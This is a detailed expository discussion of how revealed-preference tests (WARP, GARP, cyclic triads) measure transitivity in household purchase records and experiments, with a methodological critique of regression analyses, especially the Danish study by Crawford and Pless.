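Although checking groups of three prices is enough for this purpose, a search for cycles among purchases has to look beyond groups of three. In a survey that asks about every pair, any longer cycle contains a cyclic triad. But in a purchase record, many pairs of baskets can't be compared, because each was too expensive when the shopper bought the other. Cherchye and his coauthors construct records of any length in which all the purchases form one long cycle and no shorter cycle exists.

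They applied the condition to two sets of household data. The first was a Spanish survey of 1,585 households, with eight observations each on 15 kinds of nondurable goods. For 69.34 percent of the households, every group of three prices met the condition, so tests of WARP and SARP would give the same result. The prices faced by the other 486 households allowed choices that satisfy WARP but violate transitivity.

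They also tested the Spanish data against a stricter condition, which requires that the 15 goods can be combined into two composite goods without losing any price information. None of the 1,585 households met it. So the triangular condition often holds for a short record even when the shopper's choice can't be reduced to a choice between two goods.

The second data set came from the British Family Expenditure Survey and covered average spending on food, other nondurables and services in each year from 1975 to 1999. Those 25 years form 2,300 groups of three, of which 55 (2.39 percent) failed the condition. One likely reason so few failed is that spending tended to grow faster than prices. If everything is cheaper relative to spending in one year than in another, any group containing both years meets the condition automatically.

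The Spanish and British results are closer than they look. Each Spanish household has 56 groups of three prices, and a single failure puts it among the 31 percent. If each of those 486 households failed only once, about 0.5 percent of all the groups would have failed. The share of households and the share of groups differ in the same way as the share of respondents and the share of triads in a survey.

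Later authors have misread both figures. In the Spanish data, 69 percent of consumers faced prices that could not have revealed a separate failure of transitivity, but Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, writes that more than 65 percent did not satisfy transitivity. Crawford and Pless compare the British 2.39 percent with their own 7.7 percent for Danish households, although only the Danish figure depends on what people bought.

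### Fifty choices among three goods

To find out how often indirect violations occur, researchers need many choices by the same person among at least three goods, at widely varying prices. Experiments can provide such data. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed one that Ahn and co-authors had run with 154 participants in California.

Each participant made 50 choices. In each, the participant divided a budget among three accounts, where tokens had different prices. The computer drew new prices at random for every choice. Only one account would pay out. One had a one-in-three chance of being that account, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. At the end, the computer picked one choice at random and paid the participant based on that choice. The accounts serve as the goods, so WARP and GARP apply as usual.

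The table shows how many violations participants had. Each column ranks the participants separately, so a row does not describe one person.

| Position among participants | Direct violations (WARP) | All cycles (GARP) | Cycles containing no direct violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Median | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 262 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 16 | 111,506 | 2 |
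| 95th percentile | 21 | about 9 million | 6 |

Fifty choices make 1,225 pairs, so the median participant's choices directly contradicted each other in about one pair in 300. One conflicting pair can be part of a great many longer cycles, just as one reversed answer among 102 alternatives can create 100 cyclic triads. The huge numbers of GARP violations therefore don't mean that some participants were thousands of times less consistent than others.

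The last column isolates transitivity. Of the 154 participants, 25 (16.2 percent) had at least one cycle that contained no direct violation. But every participant who broke GARP, including these 25, also broke WARP, so the 20 participants (13 percent) who never broke WARP satisfied both.

The efficiency scores support the same conclusion. The median participant had an index of 0.964, whether Dembo and colleagues calculated it from WARP or from GARP, and the two scores differed for only four people. For an earlier article, *Ever since Allais* (2026), Dembo and colleagues ran an almost identical experiment with 168 participants, in which all three accounts had a known one-in-three chance. The figures were similar, and the median participant had four direct violations and seven cycles.

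A participant who had a stable cyclic preference and made no mistakes would show indirect violations but no direct ones. None of the 154 records looked like that, so dropping transitivity while keeping WARP would not exactly fit any additional participant's choices. This is a problem for theories that try to explain inconsistent choices by allowing cycles.

Some of the 154 people may still have intransitive preferences. A person with cyclic preferences who also makes mistakes would break both axioms, and the 25 could include such people. Dembo and colleagues interpret the direct violations as failures of completeness, meaning that participants could not always compare two options. That follows if people choose exactly what they prefer and never change their minds. But participants picked points on a three-dimensional graph, where a small slip can also produce a direct violation.

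Aguiar and colleagues cite two findings that suggest a larger role for transitivity. An analysis of the same 154 participants found GARP violations more extensive than direct ones. The table shows this too, but every direct violation also counts as a GARP violation, so the GARP total can't be smaller. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and co-authors, a significant fraction of participants satisfied WARP but failed GARP, which none of the 154 participants did. Participants in that experiment chose from menus of separate options instead of dividing a budget.

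Youmbi tested British household spending and rejected the hypothesis that everyone in the population has transitive preferences, but did not reject a model that allows cycles. The British survey interviews different households each year, so the test compares whole populations and can't show how many people have cycles. The test could also reject transitivity because the mix of tastes changed between years. A model that allows cycles is also easier to fit, because it allows every transitive preference too.

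### Purchases compared with survey answers

A direct violation in purchase records is like a changed answer in a survey that asks the same question twice, and an indirect violation is like a cyclic triad. The election and motive surveys asked each question only once, so they could find only cycles. Purchase records can contain both kinds of contradiction, and that alone makes cycles look less important.

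Nora ranks three meals and makes an error in 5 percent of her answers. If a survey asks her about each pair once, she gives a cycle 4.75 percent of the time. If it asks about each pair twice, she changes her answer about at least one pair 26 percent of the time, and gives a cycle without changing any answer only 0.2 percent of the time. Almost all her contradictions in the second survey are therefore changed answers to the same question, although her preferences and error rate are the same in both surveys.

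For the same reason, the 16.2 percent of participants with separate indirect violations cannot be compared with the 3.3 percent of California voters or the 39 percent of Russian students who gave intransitive answers. The participants also had far more opportunities to violate transitivity than the voters, since 50 choices contain 19,600 groups of three and each voter had only four triads.

The coin-tossing benchmark does not apply to purchase records either. In a survey, the rate of intransitivity expected from coin tossing depends on the number of alternatives, whatever they are. For someone who picks baskets at random, the expected rate depends on the prices, because they determine which baskets can be compared.

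The 2.39 percent from Britain is even less comparable, though it looks like a share of cyclic triads. It is the share of price combinations in which a certain kind of contradiction could have occurred, while cyclic triads are contradictions in what people chose.

The closest survey equivalent of an indirect violation without a direct one is a respondent who gives the same cycle twice. In Butler and Pogrebna's study, 26 of 100 participants did this for one triad. But Butler and Pogrebna designed their gambles to provoke cycles, whereas the computer in the California experiment drew its prices at random.

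## What a regression on intransitivity can show

A count of cycles describes a whole sample. To find out whether older, poorer or more impulsive people give intransitive answers more often, researchers usually give each respondent a score for intransitivity and run a regression. The regression relates the score to several characteristics at once, such as age, income and a measure of self-control, and estimates a coefficient for each.

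A coefficient is the difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in a predictor, among people who are alike on all the other predictors. When the predictor is a set of categories, such as age bands, researchers pick one as the reference and compare the others with it. Suppose the outcome is the share of triads that are cyclic, and the reference group is people aged 35 to 49. A coefficient of 0.02 for people over 65 means that their share of cyclic triads is 2 percentage points higher than that of the reference group, among people with the same income, education and other predictors.

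### Scoring respondents and choosing a model

The simplest score is 1 for a respondent with any cycle and 0 for one without. The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome is the logit:

P(cycle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))).

The x's are the predictors and the b's are the coefficients. The formula keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of a cycle by exp(b₁), so a coefficient of 0.69 doubles them. When cycles are rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability, for example from 5 to 9.5 percent.

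This score throws information away. In Tyumeneva and Vergeles's survey, a student with one cyclic triad out of 27 and the student with twelve would both get a 1. A binomial model uses the count. If a respondent has T triads, and each is cyclic with probability p, the probability of exactly d cyclic triads is

P(d) = [T! / (d!(T−d)!)] × p^d × (1−p)^(T−d),

where p depends on the predictors through the logit formula. The model assumes that the triads are independent, but one wrong answer can make several triads cyclic. Real counts therefore vary more than the model expects, and its standard errors come out too small. *Two-Part Models for Fractional Responses Defined as Ratios of Integers* extends the binomial model to allow for this extra variation.

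Researchers can also use the share of triads that are cyclic, or some other share between 0 and 1. Crawford and Pless did this for their Danish households and estimated the coefficients by ordinary least squares, which fits a straight line:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error.

These coefficients are easy to read, but the line can leave the possible range. If the average share is 5 percent and each unit of a trait lowers it by 2 points, someone three units above average has a predicted share of −1 percent. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, proposed a fractional logit, which applies the logit curve to the average share:

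E(y) = exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + …) / (1 + exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + …)).

Papke and Wooldridge introduced the fractional logit in a study of the share of a firm's employees who join its pension plan. Many economists had run regressions on log[y/(1−y)], where y is the share, but this has no value when y is 0 or 1, and about 40 percent of the plans had full participation. The share of a respondent's triads that are cyclic has the same problem, since 61 percent of Tyumeneva and Vergeles's students had none. The fractional logit can use these zeros as they are. Its estimates are reliable in large samples as long as the model has the right curve for the average share, whatever the distribution of shares around it, though researchers need to calculate the standard errors by a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

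### Turning a questionnaire into a trait score

Researchers can ask people their age, but have to infer traits such as self-control from questionnaires. These usually consist of Likert items, statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Crawford and Pless used 56 items, of which 36 came from a self-control scale, 10 from a stress scale and the rest from questions about shopping, money and well-being. Many of the statements overlap. If nearly everyone who feels nervous also feels that difficulties are piling up, a regression can't separate the effects of the two answers. Crawford and Pless therefore condensed the items into seven scores by principal components analysis.

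The analysis starts from the correlation between each pair of items. An ordinary correlation treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it understates the correlation between two opinions when the answers are coarse. A polychoric correlation assumes that each answer reflects a continuous, normally distributed opinion that the respondent has sorted into one of five categories, and it estimates the correlation between the opinions. If two opinions have a correlation of 0.6, but people say only whether they are above or below average on each, the correlation between their answers is 0.41. Answers in five categories also understate the correlation, but by less.

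Suppose a questionnaire has four items:

- z₁: "I worry about money."
- z₂: "I should save more."
- z₃: "I buy things I did not plan to buy."
- z₄: "I change my plans when something tempts me."

The two money items have a correlation of 0.6, as do the two shopping items. Each money item has a correlation of 0.2 with each shopping item. Each item is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The components are weighted sums of the items, with squared weights that add up to 1. The first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

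| Component | Formula | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | (z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)/2 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 3 | (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 4 | (z₃ − z₄)/√2 | 0.4 | 10% |

Researchers use several rules to decide how many components to keep. One is to keep those with a variance above 1, the variance of a single item. Here, only the first two qualify. Another is to plot the variances in descending order and stop where the curve flattens. A third is to treat the items as a network and count the clusters. Crawford and Pless kept seven components because two of the three rules gave seven and the results were easy to interpret.

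Researchers then usually recombine the components they kept so that each matches a group of items. In the example, this produces a money score and a shopping score. An item's loading is its correlation with a component, and the money items have loadings of 0.89 on the money score and 0.11 on the shopping score. Crawford and Pless assigned each item to the component on which it loaded most strongly, if that loading was above 0.40. They named the components after reading their items, so two researchers could give the same component different names.

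Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items in a score hang together. For k standardized items with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k−1)r).

The two money items have an alpha of 0.75. Alpha rises with both the number of items and their correlation. At an average correlation of 0.45, four items reach 0.77 and eleven reach 0.90. The alphas of the seven Danish scores range from 0.53 to 0.90. A low alpha matters because random noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient toward zero. In a regression with a single predictor, an alpha of 0.53 would cut the coefficient to about half its true size, so a trait can look irrelevant only because the questionnaire measured it badly.

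The main drawback of principal components is that researchers build them without looking at the outcome. The components summarize the questionnaire and may not predict anything else. Suppose cycles were most common among people who worry about money but see no need to save. The third component, z₁ − z₂, captures this combination, but the rule discards it because it accounts for only 10 percent of the variance. The two remaining scores are uncorrelated with it and would show no relationship with cycles. The statisticians Ali Hadi and Robert Ling described this problem in 1998. Crawford and Pless acknowledge it, and their seven components account for about half the variance in the answers.

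They therefore also used the Lasso, a regression that includes all 56 items but penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so that many of them shrink to exactly zero. The remaining items help predict the outcome, but when two items are nearly interchangeable, the Lasso may keep either one more or less by chance. Crawford and Pless applied it to the Afriat efficiency index and used the seven components for transitivity.

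### When a difference in care looks like a difference in preferences

Suppose 400 people in group A and 400 in group B each compare three alternatives. Everyone has a strict ranking, so nobody has intransitive preferences. But people in group A get 5 percent of their answers wrong, and those in group B get 10 percent wrong. The table shows the expected results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
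| People with intransitive preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% |
| People who give a cycle | 19 of 400 (4.75%) | 36 of 400 (9%) |

Ordinary least squares gives a coefficient of 0.0425 for belonging to group B, and a logit gives 0.68, which means that the odds of a cycle are about twice as high in group B. The p-value is about 0.02, so a researcher would probably report that group B is more intransitive. Group B's answers do contain more cycles, but its preferences are not more intransitive. A larger sample would only make the result look more certain, and controlling for income or education would not help unless they explained who was careless. A longer survey would widen the gap. With six alternatives, 39.5 percent of group A and 63.4 percent of group B would have at least one cycle.

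Errors can also hide a real difference. If 5.2 percent of group A had cyclic preferences and group B still had none, 9 percent of each group would give a cycle, and the regression would show no difference.

*Who pays attention in stated-choice surveys?* (Özdemir, Mohamed and colleagues, 2010) uses similar regressions on eight surveys to relate failed consistency tests to respondents' personal characteristics and the complexity of the task. As the title suggests, the paper treats failure as a sign of inattention. The same sort of coefficient could also be a sign of incoherent preferences, and a regression on the failures alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

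Economists have run into the same difficulty with attitudes to risk. Several experiments had found that people who score lower on cognitive tests are more averse to risk, but Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, argued that this relationship may be spurious. The usual test of risk aversion is a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, in which the riskier one improves with each line. A person who makes no mistakes picks the safer lottery at first and switches to the riskier one at some point. The more safe choices people make, the more risk-averse they appear.

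Andersson and colleagues imagine two people, Ann and Beth, who have the same attitude to risk, but only Beth makes mistakes. If Ann makes three safe choices on a ten-line list and Beth errs 10 percent of the time, Beth will make 3.4 safe choices on average, because she has seven chances to choose the safe option by mistake and only three to choose the risky one. She therefore looks more cautious than Ann. On a list where Ann makes seven safe choices, Beth averages 6.6 and looks less cautious.

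Andersson and colleagues gave both kinds of list to a large sample of the Danish population. Higher cognitive ability was associated with less risk aversion on one list and more on the other. They then estimated a model in which both risk aversion and the amount of random error could vary with cognitive ability. In this model, people with higher ability made fewer random choices, but the relationship between ability and risk aversion disappeared. The relationship reappeared when they did not let the amount of error vary with ability.

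Balancing the lists so that mistakes push equally in both directions also reduces the bias in measuring risk aversion. No similar adjustment exists for transitivity, because mistakes create more cycles than they hide unless intransitive preferences are common. The careless group will therefore tend to look more intransitive in any survey.

The remedy is therefore to estimate mistakes and preferences separately. If the survey asks every question twice, 9.5 percent of the answers will change in group A and 18 percent in group B, and these figures give error rates of 5 and 10 percent. Let e be the error rate, q the share of people with cyclic preferences, and x equal to 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The researcher can then fit two equations instead of one:

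e = a₀ + a₁x

q = b₀ + b₁x

The changed answers determine e, and the cycles then determine q. In the example, a₁ is 0.05 and b₁ is 0, so the groups differ in how carefully they answer but not in their preferences. With more predictors, logit curves would keep e and q between 0 and 1. Like Birnbaum's true-and-error model, the method assumes that people do not change their minds between the two rounds. If a group's preferences were less settled, the group would look more careless than it is.

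Park, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Aging and Tests of Rationality*, used another method that avoids counting cycles. They compared 21 people aged 60 to 75 with 20 people aged 18 to 30, testing whether a ranking or a threshold rule like that of Tversky's employer better described each person's choices. A regression or group comparison can then use the type of strategy as its outcome, which random slips affect less than they affect a raw count of cycles. With 41 people, though, they could find only weak evidence of a difference between the age groups.

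### Too few cases

Most surveys find few people with cycles, so a regression can show little about them. In the California survey, 49 of 1,500 voters gave intransitive answers. Alvarez and Kiewiet did not run a regression on them, and one would have detected only large differences. If a characteristic divided the voters into two equal halves, the 49 would have to split at least 32 to 17 for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level, so one half would need nearly twice the other's rate. Alvarez and Kiewiet did check whether the 14 people who voted against their stated preference stood out in education, income, ideology, gender or ethnicity. The 14 did not stand out, but with so few people only very large differences would have been visible.

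A common rule of thumb for the logit is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every predictor, which would allow four or five predictors for the 49 voters. The 29 predictors that Crawford and Pless used would leave fewer than two cases for each. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, found that the evidence for this threshold is weak. Of three earlier simulation studies, one supported it, one found it stricter than necessary and one found that serious problems can remain above it.

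Van Smeden and colleagues ran their own simulations, with 10,000 data sets for each of 465 scenarios. With six to ten cases per predictor, the standard logit exaggerated the coefficient by 8 percent on average and by 31 percent in the worst scenario. The bias was always away from zero, so associations looked stronger than they were. Firth's correction, a modified method, reduced the average bias to less than 1 percent, but the estimates remain imprecise because there are still too few cases.

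In small samples the logit can also fail to give a finite coefficient. This happens when a predictor perfectly separates respondents with cycles from those without, or when everyone in one group has the same outcome. In the budget poll by Amster and colleagues, 7 of 76 participants had a cycle. If half of the participants were women, a difference between the sexes would be significant only if all 7 were of the same sex, since even a 6 to 1 split could easily be chance. But if all 7 were women, the best-fitting coefficient would be infinite, and the software would return a huge number or fail to converge. Firth's correction would still give a finite estimate.

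When an outcome is rare, R², the usual measure of fit, can also be low even if groups differ greatly. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for. In the example of groups A and B, group membership accounts for only 0.7 percent of the variation in who gives a cycle, although group B's rate is almost twice group A's. Most of the variation comes from which people happened to slip, which no characteristic can predict.

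### Unequal chances to fail

Respondents who answer more questions have more chances to give a cycle, so a yes-or-no outcome makes those who stop early look more consistent. A binomial model corrects for this by using each person's own number of triads.

A regression on intransitivity would count the 77 Californians who expressed no preference in any pair among the most coherent people in the sample. If they were also the least interested in politics, lack of interest would seem to improve coherence. Alvarez and Kiewiet suspect instead that interest, information and consistent preferences go together, but their survey lacked the questions needed to test this.

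In purchase records, the number of observations can differ greatly between households. The Danish households shopped on 129 days of the year on average, with a standard deviation of 69, and longer records tend to have a lower efficiency index. Crawford and Pless decided against adding the number of shopping days as a predictor. Age, income and family size help determine how often people shop, so holding the number of days constant would remove part of the differences that the regression is meant to measure. The households also scan their own purchases, so the number of recorded days may depend on how diligent they are. Crawford and Pless report that including such controls made little difference to their main findings.

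### Many predictors at once

A predictor with no real relationship to the outcome has a 5 percent chance of being significant at the 5 percent level. With 29 such predictors, the chance that at least one is significant is 77 percent if the tests are independent. At the 10 percent level, that chance rises to 95 percent, and about three of the 29 would be significant on average. In Crawford and Pless's regression on transitivity, seven of 29 predictors were significant at that level. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the regression cannot show which of the seven are really related to transitivity.

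A simple protection against false positives is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 29 predictors, an overall threshold of 5 percent means each needs a p-value below about 0.0017. When relationships are weak, this will miss many real ones. Repeating the analysis on new respondents is better, because a chance result is unlikely to recur with the same sign. It also guards against a less visible kind of multiple testing, in which researchers try the yes-or-no score, the count and the share, and report the one that gives the clearest result.

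### Correlation and cause

Even a coefficient that survives all this shows only an association. If people who worry about money had fewer cycles, the reason could be that worry makes people careful, that careful people are more inclined to worry, or that a tight budget causes both the worry and the care. Adding income to the regression addresses the last possibility only to the extent that income measures how tight the budget is.

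An experiment can give better evidence about causes than a regression, because the researchers change the supposed cause. In one experiment, researchers compared the choices that the same people made sober and after an intoxicating dose of alcohol, using a statistical model that separated stable preferences with errors from preferences that vary. Alcohol did not seem to play a major role in whether people violated transitivity. Researchers can't assign people an age or an education, so they have to rely on regressions for those characteristics.

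## The Danish household study

Crawford and Pless use a year of purchases by Danish households to relate failures of transitivity to both demographic characteristics and personality in a single regression. They find several associations, but all are small, and their measure of these failures depends heavily on unobserved prices.

### The households and the questionnaire

The households belong to a consumer panel called YouGov Shopper Denmark. In each household, the main shopper scans the barcode of everything the household buys and reports the quantity and the amount paid. Crawford and Pless started with 2.2 million purchases from 2015 and removed purchases made abroad, incomplete records and obvious typing errors. This left 2,400 households and 49,068 products. The analysis covers the 1,664 households that also completed the questionnaires.

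These households bought an average of 488 different products over the year, about eight per trip. The main shoppers were 57 years old on average, and 77 percent were women. One-person households made up 36 percent of the sample.

The table shows the seven principal components from the questionnaire.

| Component | Items | An item that belongs to it | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress and anxiety | 11 | Feeling nervous and stressed | 0.90 |
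| Spontaneity and disinhibition | 11 | Blurting out whatever is on one's mind | 0.81 |
| Conscientiousness and reliability | 6 | Always being on time | 0.68 |
| Poor health self-regulation | 5 | Finding it hard to break bad habits | 0.71 |
| Financial concerns | 4 | Feeling that one should save more | 0.81 |
| Perceived control | 4 | Feeling on top of things | 0.74 |
| Shopping impulsivity | 4 | Buying things one did not plan to buy | 0.53 |

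### Filling in the missing prices

To test WARP or GARP, a researcher needs to know what a basket bought on one day would have cost on another, but the panel records a price only when a household buys something. If a household buys eight of its 488 products on a trip, about 98 percent of that day's prices are missing. Gaps this large are normal for barcode data. In *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices*, Crawford and Polisson (2016) describe a typical shopper in a British panel who bought 2,901 products over 207 days, with 98.4 percent of the prices missing.

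Earlier studies of purchase records mostly avoided the problem of missing prices by adding up each household's spending by month and by broad category. Crawford and Pless object that this requires strong assumptions about preferences and can hide contradictions between individual products. They instead fill each gap with a price drawn at random from the recorded prices of the same product. If half of the recorded purchases of a coffee were at 60 kroner and half at 30, each price is drawn half the time. They then calculate the household's Afriat efficiency index. They do this 1,000 times, drawing new prices each time, and average the results.

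### The incidence of transitivity failures

To test transitivity, Crawford and Pless calculate the index under both WARP and GARP for each set of prices. GARP also counts violations that arise through chains of purchases, so its score is never higher. A household's incidence of transitivity failures is the share of the 1,000 sets in which the two scores differ. The mean across households is 7.7 percent. They conclude that the vast majority of violations don't depend on transitivity.

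The 7.7 percent is a share of simulated data sets, not of violations, purchases or households, so it can't support that conclusion directly. The efficiency index depends only on the contradiction that is hardest to remove, so a severe direct violation can hide a cycle. Nora's canteen purchases from Monday to Wednesday formed a cycle without a direct violation. Suppose she also goes there on Thursday, when she pays $2 for curry while pasta costs 80 cents, and on Friday, when she pays $2 for pasta while curry costs 80 cents. Soup is too expensive on both days. The contradiction between these two purchases disappears only when e falls to 0.4. Her score is now 0.4 under both axioms, so this measure would no longer count the earlier cycle, even though it is still in her record.

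In the California experiment, 25 participants had a cycle containing no direct violation, but the two efficiency scores differed for only four. The Danish measure corresponds to the smaller count, so the share of simulated data sets that contain some separate indirect violation is probably well above 7.7 percent.

A household's incidence also reflects the researchers' uncertainty about prices. If they knew every price, they would calculate each score once, and the incidence would be 0 or 100 percent, depending on whether the two scores differed. An incidence of 7.7 percent means that the scores differ under 77 of 1,000 guesses about the prices, not that the household is intransitive 7.7 percent of the time.

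A gap between the scores also does not show that a household has a stable cyclic preference. Purchases that satisfy WARP but not GARP would be consistent with such a preference, as Dembo and colleagues point out, but the Danish households usually fall far short of both axioms. A household that scores 0.50 under GARP and 0.52 under WARP satisfies WARP only if the researcher ignores every alternative that cost more than about half of what the household spent.

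It is hard to say whether 7.7 percent is high or low, because the coin-tossing benchmark doesn't apply to purchases. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that how often a random shopper would violate GARP depends heavily on the number of goods. In their example with two purchases, 82 percent of all possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95 percent when there are three. In their simulations with price variation modeled on American grocery data, 95 percent of random records with 50 purchases and 20 goods satisfied GARP.

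This is because a random shopper with many goods to choose from usually spreads her money thinly across them. Every cycle contains at least one step in which the rejected basket was cheap although prices that day were high on average. Such a basket must be weighted heavily toward the few goods that were cheap, and a thinly spread basket almost never is.

Based on these simulations, Danish households with hundreds of products should rarely violate GARP, but their average efficiency is only 0.51. Unlike the random shopper, they buy about eight products at a time. A better benchmark would be simulated shoppers who pick eight products at random and face the same drawn prices, but Crawford and Pless do not report one.

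### The regression on transitivity failures

Crawford and Pless regress the incidence of transitivity failures on the seven components and 22 demographic variables. They run a similar regression with the efficiency index as the outcome. In the table, positive numbers mean better choices in the efficiency column and more failures in the transitivity column. A dash means the p-value is above 0.1.

| Predictor | Efficiency index | p below | Transitivity failures | p below |
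|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stress and anxiety | 0.017 | 0.01 | 0.000 | – |
| Spontaneity and disinhibition | −0.002 | – | −0.002 | – |
| Conscientiousness and reliability | −0.006 | – | 0.001 | – |
| Poor health self-regulation | 0.000 | – | −0.001 | – |
| Financial concerns | 0.017 | 0.01 | −0.003 | 0.05 |
| Perceived control | −0.005 | – | −0.001 | – |
| Shopping impulsivity | −0.005 | – | 0.005 | 0.01 |
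| Woman is main shopper | −0.033 | 0.01 | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| Age 16–34 | 0.066 | 0.05 | −0.011 | – |
| Age 50–64 | −0.030 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Age 65 and over | −0.066 | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.1 |
| Income 250,000–500,000 kroner | −0.017 | – | −0.004 | – |
| Income 500,000–800,000 kroner | −0.026 | – | −0.006 | – |
| Income above 800,000 kroner | −0.029 | – | −0.018 | 0.01 |
| Urban area | −0.007 | – | 0.005 | 0.1 |
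| Capital region | −0.023 | 0.1 | 0.006 | – |
| More than one person | −0.016 | – | −0.005 | – |
| Children aged 7–14 | 0.066 | 0.01 | 0.009 | – |
| Children aged 15–20 | 0.045 | 0.05 | −0.003 | – |
| R² (adjusted R²) | 0.102 (0.086) | | 0.041 (0.024) | |

The comparison groups are ages 35 to 49 and incomes under 250,000 kroner. The table omits education, employment and children under 7, which all have p-values of at least 0.1 in the transitivity regression. The four education coefficients are all within 0.2 percentage points of zero.

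The largest significant coefficient is for households with incomes above 800,000 kroner. Their incidence is 1.8 percentage points lower than that of the poorest group, a difference equal to nearly a quarter of the mean incidence. But only 6 percent of the sample, or about 100 households, have incomes that high, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 3.2 points. Households in which a woman does the shopping have an incidence 0.9 points lower than those in which a man does.

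The personality effects are even smaller. Judging by the standard errors, one unit on a component is about one standard deviation. A shopper two standard deviations above average on impulsivity would have an incidence of about 8.7 percent instead of 7.7, and one equally far above average on financial concerns would have about 7.1 percent. The impulsivity score has a low alpha, so its true relationship with incidence may be somewhat stronger.

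The 29 predictors together account for 4.1 percent of the variation. In a sample of this size, 29 variables unrelated to transitivity would account for about 1.7 percent by chance, so the adjusted figure is only 2.4 percent.

Still, chance is unlikely to explain all the results. Seven predictors are significant at the 10 percent level, including four at the 5 percent level and two at the 1 percent level. By chance, about 1.5 would be significant at the 5 percent level and 0.3 at the 1 percent level. A joint test rejects the hypothesis that all 29 coefficients are zero (p < 0.001).

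It is much harder to say which of the seven are real. The stricter threshold for 29 tests is a p-value of about 0.0017. The coefficients for women and high earners miss it, and those for financial concerns, both older age groups and urban area miss it by a wide margin. Shopping impulsivity is close to the threshold, but the figures are too rounded to tell which side it falls on.

The age and income coefficients are more convincing as patterns than individually. Intransitivity rises from the youngest group to the oldest and falls with each step up in income. A test for a steady trend might have been significant even where the separate bands are not. The shares Crawford and Pless report for the income bands add up to only 90 percent, but the regression includes all 1,664 households, so the poorest group may also contain about 170 households whose income is unknown.

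### Efficiency and transitivity point in different directions

Crawford and Pless take the average efficiency index of 0.51 to mean that households waste almost half of their everyday budget. Women score 3.3 points lower than men on this index. High earners score 4.4 points lower than the poorest group in a regression without the personality components. When those components are included, the gap is 2.9 points and not significant. Yet women and high earners have fewer transitivity failures.

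How the two measures are related could explain part of this reversal. Nora's Thursday and Friday purchases both lowered her efficiency and hid her cycle. If women and high earners have more severe direct violations, their GARP scores will less often be lower than their WARP scores, so they will appear more transitive without having more coherent preferences. This can't be the whole explanation, because shoppers over 65 do worse on both measures and people with financial concerns do better on both. The correlation between the two scores would help settle this, but Crawford and Pless do not report it.

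Crawford and Pless are more interested in worry. Stress and financial concerns both went with higher efficiency, about 1.7 points for each standard deviation. They suggest that worried people pay more attention to prices, at least for everyday purchases, which they can control. Anxiety or depression and the wish for better control of spending were among the most useful predictors in all three versions of their Lasso. Planning purchases ahead also went with higher efficiency, and having saved for a pension went with lower efficiency. They think this supports the idea that worry matters more than a person's actual finances. But someone with a pension may be better off than someone without one in the same broad income band.

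The result for worry only partly carries over to transitivity. Financial concerns are associated with slightly fewer transitivity failures, but the coefficient for stress and anxiety is zero to three decimal places. Shopping impulsivity is associated with more transitivity failures but has no significant relationship with efficiency. Crawford and Pless find this intuitive because impulsive shoppers should have less stable preferences. But unstable preferences should also produce direct contradictions, and the evidence for those is weak.

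One table in the paper ranks groups of predictors of efficiency, with age first at 16.6 percent and income near the bottom at 0.3 percent. These percentages are shares of the total size of the coefficients. The paper describes them as shares of the explained variation, but the two differ when predictors are correlated.

### What the drawn prices can create

Suppose a household buys coffee for 60 kroner on Monday and wine for 60 kroner on Thursday. Both products sometimes sell for 30, but on these two days both cost 60, so the household has done nothing inconsistent. Crawford and Pless don't know the price of wine on Monday or of coffee on Thursday, so they draw them at random. If each product sells at half price half of the time, both missing prices are 30 in a quarter of the draws. The household then appears to have bought each product when the other was half the price, which gives it an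 efficiency index of 0.5.

The same can happen with a cycle if the household also buys cheese for 60 kroner on Saturday. If the draws make only wine cheap on Monday, only cheese cheap on Thursday and only coffee cheap on Saturday, the purchases form a cycle that scores 0.5 under GARP and 1 under WARP. This raises the household's incidence of transitivity failures, although it faced the same price for all three products on all three days.

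Draws can also hide real contradictions, but the two kinds of error don't cancel out in the efficiency index. An average record of 129 shopping days contains 8,256 pairs, and a single false contradiction among them can lower the score for the year. The drawn prices may therefore be one reason the average score is 0.51, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 in two earlier studies of American grocery purchases. Crawford and Pless attribute the difference to having five times as many observations per household, a wider range of goods and no grouping of products. They do not consider whether their drawn prices contributed.

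The prices may be drawn from the wrong distribution, and drawing more of them would not fix that. With 1,000 draws, the random error in a typical household's incidence is already less than one percentage point. Crawford and Polisson note that a shopper might not buy a product because it cost more than she was willing to pay, because the shop didn't have it, or because she didn't need any that day. Each reason calls for a different treatment, and researchers usually can't tell which one applies.

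If shoppers often skip a product because it is expensive that day, the recorded prices are lower on average than the prices shoppers faced. Prices drawn from these records will therefore make rejected products look too cheap and too many baskets look affordable. The prices are also drawn independently, whereas a household that shops at one store faces that store's prices for everything.

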